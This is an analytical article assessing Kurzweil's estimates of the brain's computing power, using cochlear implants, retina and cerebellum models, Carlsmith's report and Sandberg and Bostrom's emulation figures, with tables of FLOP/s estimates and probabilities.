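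The technology's history also suggests that computing power isn't the main constraint. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* (2021) says that ACE dates from around 2000 and differs from the program before it mainly in sending 900 pulses a second per channel instead of 250. By 2011, according to *Clinical evaluation of cochlear implant sound coding*, processors had plenty of capacity, and designers were more concerned about battery size.

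Extra computing does help with background noise. The 11 users in the 2025 trial also wore a hearing aid in the other ear, and with both devices they recognised 60 percent of words against background talk. When the hearing aid used a neural network to remove noise, the score rose to 79 percent. But in healthy hearing the brain does most of the noise removal, so the network's computing shouldn't count towards the amount needed to replace the cochlea.

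### Brainstem implants

Some people can't use a cochlear implant because their inner ear or auditory nerve is missing or badly damaged. Surgeons can instead place electrodes on the cochlear nucleus, the first stage of auditory processing in the brain. Fewer than 2,000 people have had this kind of brainstem implant, and the results vary. *Phoneme discrimination and localization performance in children with cochlear implants* (2025) tested 17 children with a brainstem implant on one side and a cochlear implant on the other. It found no significant difference in how well they located sounds using either device alone or both together.

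A brainstem implant stimulates the cochlear nucleus but does not replace it. The surviving cells still have to process the signals and pass them on, so the speed of the implant's processor can't be used to estimate how much computing the cells' work would take.

### Scaling up from the cochlear implant

A cochlear implant does replace tissue, and its computing needs are easy to scale up. Spread over the 3,500 inner hair cells of a healthy ear, 4.9 × 10^6 operations per second comes to 1,400 per cell. Hair cells aren't neurons, but if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons needed the same amount, the total would be:

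1,400 × 86 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second

This is almost exactly Kurzweil's estimate from hearing, but it comes from a device whose users perceive pitch poorly and have trouble telling where sounds come from. The same calculation for CARFAC, which reproduces much more of what the cochlea does, gives about 5 × 10^15.

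## Why the cost of a model is not the cost of the region's function

To get from the cost of running a program to a figure for the whole brain, Kurzweil had to assume three things:

1. The model does what the brain region does.
2. The computing power the model uses is the computing power the region's function requires.
3. The rest of the brain needs as much computing power per neuron, or per gram, as that region.

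An estimate based on the computing power a program uses will be too low if the program does only part of the region's work, and too high if it does the work wastefully. Many programs have both faults, and you can't tell which is larger from the computing power alone.

### How much of a region's work a model does

People who model a brain region choose some published findings about it, write software that reproduces them, and test the software on tasks they have also chosen. If the results agree with the biology, the software has captured those findings, but the region may do much more. Measuring the share of a region's functions that a model performs would require a complete list of those functions, which nobody has for most of the brain.

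Even for the retina, which neuroscientists understand unusually well, the list of known functions keeps growing. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, based his estimate only on detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith noted that the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, adapts to different light levels and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

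The function of a region of the cerebral cortex is even harder to specify. Several neuroscientists told Carlsmith that the traditional picture of one simple job per region is wrong. In mice, neurons in the primary visual cortex also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to an image changes with where the mouse thinks it is in a virtual maze. In recordings from 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, the image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing for only about half the neurons, and an average of 28 percent for that half.

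In *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a blogger ran into this problem after collecting most of the data for an estimate. The algorithms didn't join up blurred fragments from successive glances or work out how a scene changes over time, as the visual cortex does. The blogger concluded that the assumption that algorithms covered what a brain region does "doesn't hold up". Hearing was no better as a starting point, because the speech-recognition programs of the time couldn't follow one voice in a crowd as well as people can.

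A complete wiring diagram doesn't guarantee high coverage either. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that models had reproduced specific behaviours.

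Better recordings might not reveal everything a region does. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this on a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, and they analysed it with the computer equivalents of standard neuroscience methods. According to Carlsmith, they found interesting patterns in the data but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

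### Putting a number on coverage

When Carlsmith tried the functional method on the visual cortex, he added the term for coverage that Kurzweil's formula lacks:

whole-brain cost = program's cost × increase needed to match people ÷ share of the brain's capacity the task uses

His program was EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and needs about 10^9 floating-point operations for each. People can recognise roughly ten images a second, so he started from 10^10 FLOP/s. Three sets of assumptions gave these results:

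| Share of the brain's capacity | Increase needed to match people | Whole-brain total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 0.003 to 0.03 percent | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The same program on the same task thus gives totals that differ by a factor of up to 30,000. Carlsmith admitted that he had more or less made up the thousandfold increase. He also doubted that the share of capacity was a meaningful quantity, and used a borrowed analogy to compare estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no answer, even though "at least a millionth" seems like a safe one.

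Kurzweil's hearing estimate needs the same correction, because the areas of auditory cortex he counted do more than locate sounds. If locating sounds uses only a tenth of their capacity, his whole-brain total rises from 10^14 to 10^15.

### Computation that the function doesn't need

To show how an estimate can come out too high, Carlsmith used the V100 processor. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick:

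2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 ticks per second = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. A single multiplication uses thousands of transistors, and the estimate includes the operations needed to simulate every one of them.

The same problem arises in simulations of computer chips. When a group simulated the 6502 microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulated chip ran at about 1,000 cycles a second on a computer running at about a billion. The computer used about a million of its own cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502, even though the chip could do very little in one cycle.

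A neuron-by-neuron simulation may also do unnecessary work, although Carlsmith warned against mapping neurons onto transistors. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably, whereas a computer can store the quantity once. One analysis that Carlsmith cites found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If the rest of the brain uses only those variables, a program could calculate them directly without simulating the neurons. Carlsmith put this possibility at the top of his list for further research.

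Estimates of the computing power needed to match the retina depend heavily on what a model has to reproduce. Two neural networks, from 2017 and 2019, predict the firing of the cells that send the retina's output to the brain. Scaled up to the whole retina, they imply about 10^14 and 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 and 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The 2019 network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of 2,500 cells from an image of 50 by 50 pixels. That is twice what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten much larger colour images a second.

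Moravec's figure may be too low because it leaves out some of what the retina does. The network models may be much larger than the retina's function requires, and they must reproduce the timing of nerve impulses, which a machine that processed images differently could ignore. Carlsmith would have been surprised if the missing functions explained the whole gap between Moravec's figure and the networks. The cochlea models CoNNear and CARFAC differ in a similar way.

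The resources a function requires also depend on the machine. Kurzweil pointed out that one transistor used as an analogue device can multiply two values, which takes thousands of transistors in a digital circuit. Brain tissue may similarly get some of its results directly from its physical properties, while a digital computer has to calculate them step by step.

### When a model can leave detail out

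Kurzweil's case for functional models depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, called scale separation. A system has it if one can predict its large-scale behaviour without following its small-scale parts. For example, a programmer can predict a computer's logic operations without following the currents in its circuits. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies affect large ones, so predicting the flow requires simulating both.

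Nobody knows whether the brain has this property or, if so, at what scale. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the cut-off might be at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry. They thought a cut-off at minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex, was perhaps less likely. Kurzweil's formula for a whole region would need a cut-off at an even larger scale.

They estimated how much computing power a real-time model of the human brain would need at different levels of detail:

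| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons that fire impulses | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron's branches | 10^22 |
| The same, plus concentrations of chemicals involved in metabolism and signalling | 10^25 |

Most participants at their 2007 workshop expected that copying a brain would require one of the last three. Copying a brain is more demanding than achieving human-level abilities, which was all that Kurzweil's functional estimates required.

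Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

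By these definitions, Watts's software is a simulation. A simulation can need much less computing than an emulation, but its builders can vouch only for what they have tested. An emulation copies the causes of behaviour, so there is more reason to expect it to do well in new situations, but it uses some of its computing on detail that may not matter. A model that needs little computing and has wide coverage would be the best basis for Kurzweil's method, but it is also the hardest kind to verify.

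To find out which details matter, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building the most detailed model possible of a small system, then simplifying it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed. Because the question was still open in 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues recommended a similar programme, starting with worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish. They added that the field had no standard criteria for judging an emulation.

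### When the cost is an upper or a lower bound

A model's cost would still be useful if it were always too high or always too low. To see why it isn't, let

- *M* be the computing power the model uses,
- *m* be the least that any program would need to do the same jobs as the model, and
- *R* be the least that any program would need to do all of the region's jobs.

A model uses at least the minimum computing power needed for the tasks it performs. The region's full function includes those tasks, so it also needs at least that much. But these two facts don't settle whether the model uses more computing power than the region's full function needs. Suppose the model uses 10^10 FLOP/s for tasks that need only 10^8. As an estimate for the region, the model's figure would be ten times too high if the full function needs 10^9 FLOP/s, and a hundred times too low if it needs 10^12.

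If a model's coverage is complete, *m* and *R* are the same, so *M* is an upper bound on the computing the region's function needs. Even a wasteful program would prove that this much is enough. A replacement test would be strong evidence of complete coverage if the animal or person could still do everything the original tissue made possible, but neither the cerebellar chip nor the cochlear implant has come close to that.

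*M* would be a lower bound only if the model were the most efficient program possible for the jobs it does. Proving that no more efficient program exists is usually very difficult. The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to perform at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, using much of its capacity. Identifying such a task and finding the most efficient program for it would give a much firmer basis for an estimate than either of Kurzweil's models.

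An upper bound on the computing one region needs doesn't automatically give one for the whole brain, because other regions may need more per neuron or per gram. The retina probably changes less with experience than the cortex does, and it has fewer feedback connections. Both differences suggest that the cortex might need more. Moravec argued the opposite, saying that evolution has packed the retina with more computation than average tissue because vision is so important. Carlsmith found that several specialists on the retina were open to using it as the basis for a whole-brain estimate.

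The functional method gives far too low an estimate when it is based on a task the brain does badly. A computer can multiply two long numbers in one operation. If a person needs 100 seconds and uses 1 percent of the brain, the method gives a whole-brain total of one FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who used mental multiplication as an example, thought that recognising objects was a fairer test because survival has long depended on it. Survival has also long depended on locating sounds, so this objection only slightly weakens the estimate from Watts's work.

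### How the two estimates fare

Kurzweil's estimate from the Texas program is really mechanistic, because it multiplies the computation needed to simulate one neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. Carlsmith did the same calculation for standard neuron models updated every millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, he got about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s with the simplest integrate-and-fire model and about 10^15 with a somewhat richer model, the same as Kurzweil's figure.

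So Kurzweil could have reached 10^15 from the equations for a single neuron, without a working cerebellum model. The program learned to time blinks, which shows that a network of very simple neurons can learn a real skill, but his figure would have been the same if the program had learned nothing.

The Texas program is the kind of model for which Sandberg and Bostrom gave 10^18 FLOP/s, a thousand times Kurzweil's figure. Their figure is equivalent to one operation per millisecond for each of 10^15 synapses, while Kurzweil counted neurons. Counting every synapse every millisecond probably overstates the computation needed, because most synapses are silent in any given millisecond and a program can skip them.

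Neither number measures how much computing the cerebellum's function requires. The ReNaChip project triggered learned blinks with a model that needed a tiny fraction of the Texas program's computing, so the Texas figure is far too high for that response. It may be too low for everything else the cerebellum does. We would need to know what that other work involves to tell which error is larger.

Kurzweil's hearing estimate is a functional one, because Watts's software did not simulate neurons. Its main weakness is that it covers only locating sounds and separating voices, which are a small part of what people do with the auditory cortex, so the whole-brain total is probably too low. But the figure of 10^11 cps could be too high for those two tasks, particularly as it seems to have been a projection rather than a measurement of a finished program.

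Other readers have disagreed about which method Kurzweil used. A Foresight Institute article said his estimates assume that neuron-level simulation would be necessary, while Moravec's assume shortcuts. That description fits Kurzweil's calculation from the Texas program but not the one from Watts's model.

### The artificial pancreas

Kurzweil's main defence was a comparison with insulin implants, which control blood glucose without copying the pancreas's cells. He also argued that most of a neuron's complexity keeps the cell alive rather than processing information. Both points are good reasons to expect a functional model to need less computing than a detailed simulation.

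The insulin implant's designers know exactly what it has to do, an advantage that the designers of most brain models lack. It must keep blood glucose within a certain range, and a sensor can check whether it does. The designers can therefore ignore everything about the pancreas that doesn't affect glucose, and they will find out quickly if they have left out something important.

Most brain regions have no equivalent of the glucose reading. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told Carlsmith that researchers can't judge which details of a circuit matter until they understand its function, and that for most of the brain they lack this understanding. Exceptions include locating a sound, where the correct answer is a direction that anyone can measure, and blinking before a puff of air. The pancreas analogy works for these two tasks, but not for the whole auditory cortex or cerebellum.

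### How independent the estimates were

The agreement among Kurzweil's estimates from the retina, hearing and the cerebellum would be strong evidence if each estimate could easily have differed from the others and their errors had different causes.

The choice of scaling factor can change an estimate greatly. Carlsmith scaled up Moravec's retina figure by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses and energy use, and got totals from 10^12 to 10^15. There is some case for each of these measures. Since one estimate can vary a thousandfold depending on the measure used, it isn't surprising that versions of three estimates fall within a factor of ten of each other.

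The retina and hearing estimates are also likely to share an error. Both start from sensory processing tasks that engineers already knew how to automate. If those tasks were only a small part of what the tissue does, both totals would be too low and would still agree. The cerebellum estimate is more independent because it is based on the computing power needed to simulate cells, but it is close to the others only when scaled by the number of neurons instead of synapses.

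Other tasks give different answers. Carlsmith's report lists the Watts figure in a table with two estimates by the engineer Eric Drexler:

| Task | Computing power for the task | Assumed share of the brain | Whole-brain total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (Drexler) | 10^9 FLOP/s | More than 0.1 percent | 10^12 |
| Translation (Drexler) | 10^11 FLOP/s | 1 percent | 10^13 |
| Locating sounds (Kurzweil, from Watts) | 10^11 cps | 0.1 percent | 10^14 |

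Drexler's whole-brain estimate from speech recognition and Kurzweil's from locating sounds differ by a factor of 100, even though both are hearing tasks and were assigned about the same share of the brain. Recognising speech is surely no simpler than working out where it comes from, so the difference probably reflects how each author arrived at a computing figure more than anything about the brain. Carlsmith said he hadn't tried to vet any of the three estimates. The table doesn't include Kurzweil's cerebellum estimate.

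Besides the figure he recalled from his 1993 debate with Minsky, Kurzweil had published an estimate in a 1999 book. Sandberg and Bostrom list it as 2 × 10^16, the product of 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections and 200 calculations a second. His cautious 2005 figure of 10^16 is half of that. A person who already has a figure in mind is less likely to question an input that leads to it, though the similarity doesn't mean that Kurzweil adjusted his later estimates to fit.

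The published estimates of the brain's computing power that Sandberg and Bostrom collected range from about 10^12 to 10^28 operations a second. The highest counts protein filaments inside cells as computing elements. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces their list and warns that some entries don't look credible. Leaving out the least credible ones narrows the range, but it would still be much wider than the one Kurzweil presented.

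### Why Carlsmith gave the functional method less weight

Carlsmith trusted functional estimates less than mechanistic ones for three reasons. He was unsure how much computing it would take to reproduce the functions fully, what the visual cortex was doing, and how closely the retina resembled the rest of the brain. He focused on vision but expected estimates from other tasks to have similar problems.

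He still found some use for functional estimates. His estimates from the visual cortex mostly fell within the mechanistic range he considered plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he took this as weak evidence that the range wasn't much too low. He also thought the functional method was especially relevant to forecasting how much computing power the first human-built systems with the brain's abilities would use. Those systems will run on software that people have managed to write or train, whether or not it is efficient, and functional estimates are based on such software.

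The mechanistic range also depends on guesswork. The lower half of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^15, allows about one operation each time an impulse reaches a synapse. The upper half allows about 100, to cover learning and the processing in a neuron's branches. He noticed that some experts tended to start with simple models that had worked and wanted proof that more detail was necessary, while others started with the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that some of it could be left out. Because there is so little evidence, an expert's starting point can largely determine the estimate.

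Carlsmith put probabilities on one version of the question. He imagined a model that could do what the brain does and had a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, with each playing roughly its biological role. He gave these chances for the least computing power such a model would need:

| FLOP/s | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | About 15 percent |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | About 30 percent |
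| 10^15 to 10^17 | About 30 percent |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | About 20 percent |
| Above 10^21 | About 5 percent |

On these odds, Kurzweil's cerebellum figure of 10^15 has about a 45 percent chance of being enough for such a model. A program that didn't have to imitate every neuron might need less, which is partly why Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities by any method.

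### Estimates since 2020

Some later authors have adopted one of these numbers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith as its benchmark for a human brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, the same as Kurzweil's cautious figure, but gets it from studies that count events at synapses. It treats the number as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed could reproduce a mind. It cites published estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 and attributes the spread to the lack of any standard answer to how much computation a brain does.

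*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per impulse and by the maximum possible firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 impulses a second, so the result is a peak capacity. At an average of ten impulses a second, the same calculation gives about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s.

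*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) compares the computing needs of several kinds of brain model on one chart. Some simulate individual neurons, some track average activity across regions, and one only predicts brain-scan readings from features of what a person sees or hears. The paper warns that the models don't perform equivalent tasks, so the points where the curves cross don't show where one kind of model becomes a better use of computing power than another. A researcher may choose a model that needs more computing power because it allows experiments on the mechanism, or one that needs less because it can run thousands of times with different settings.
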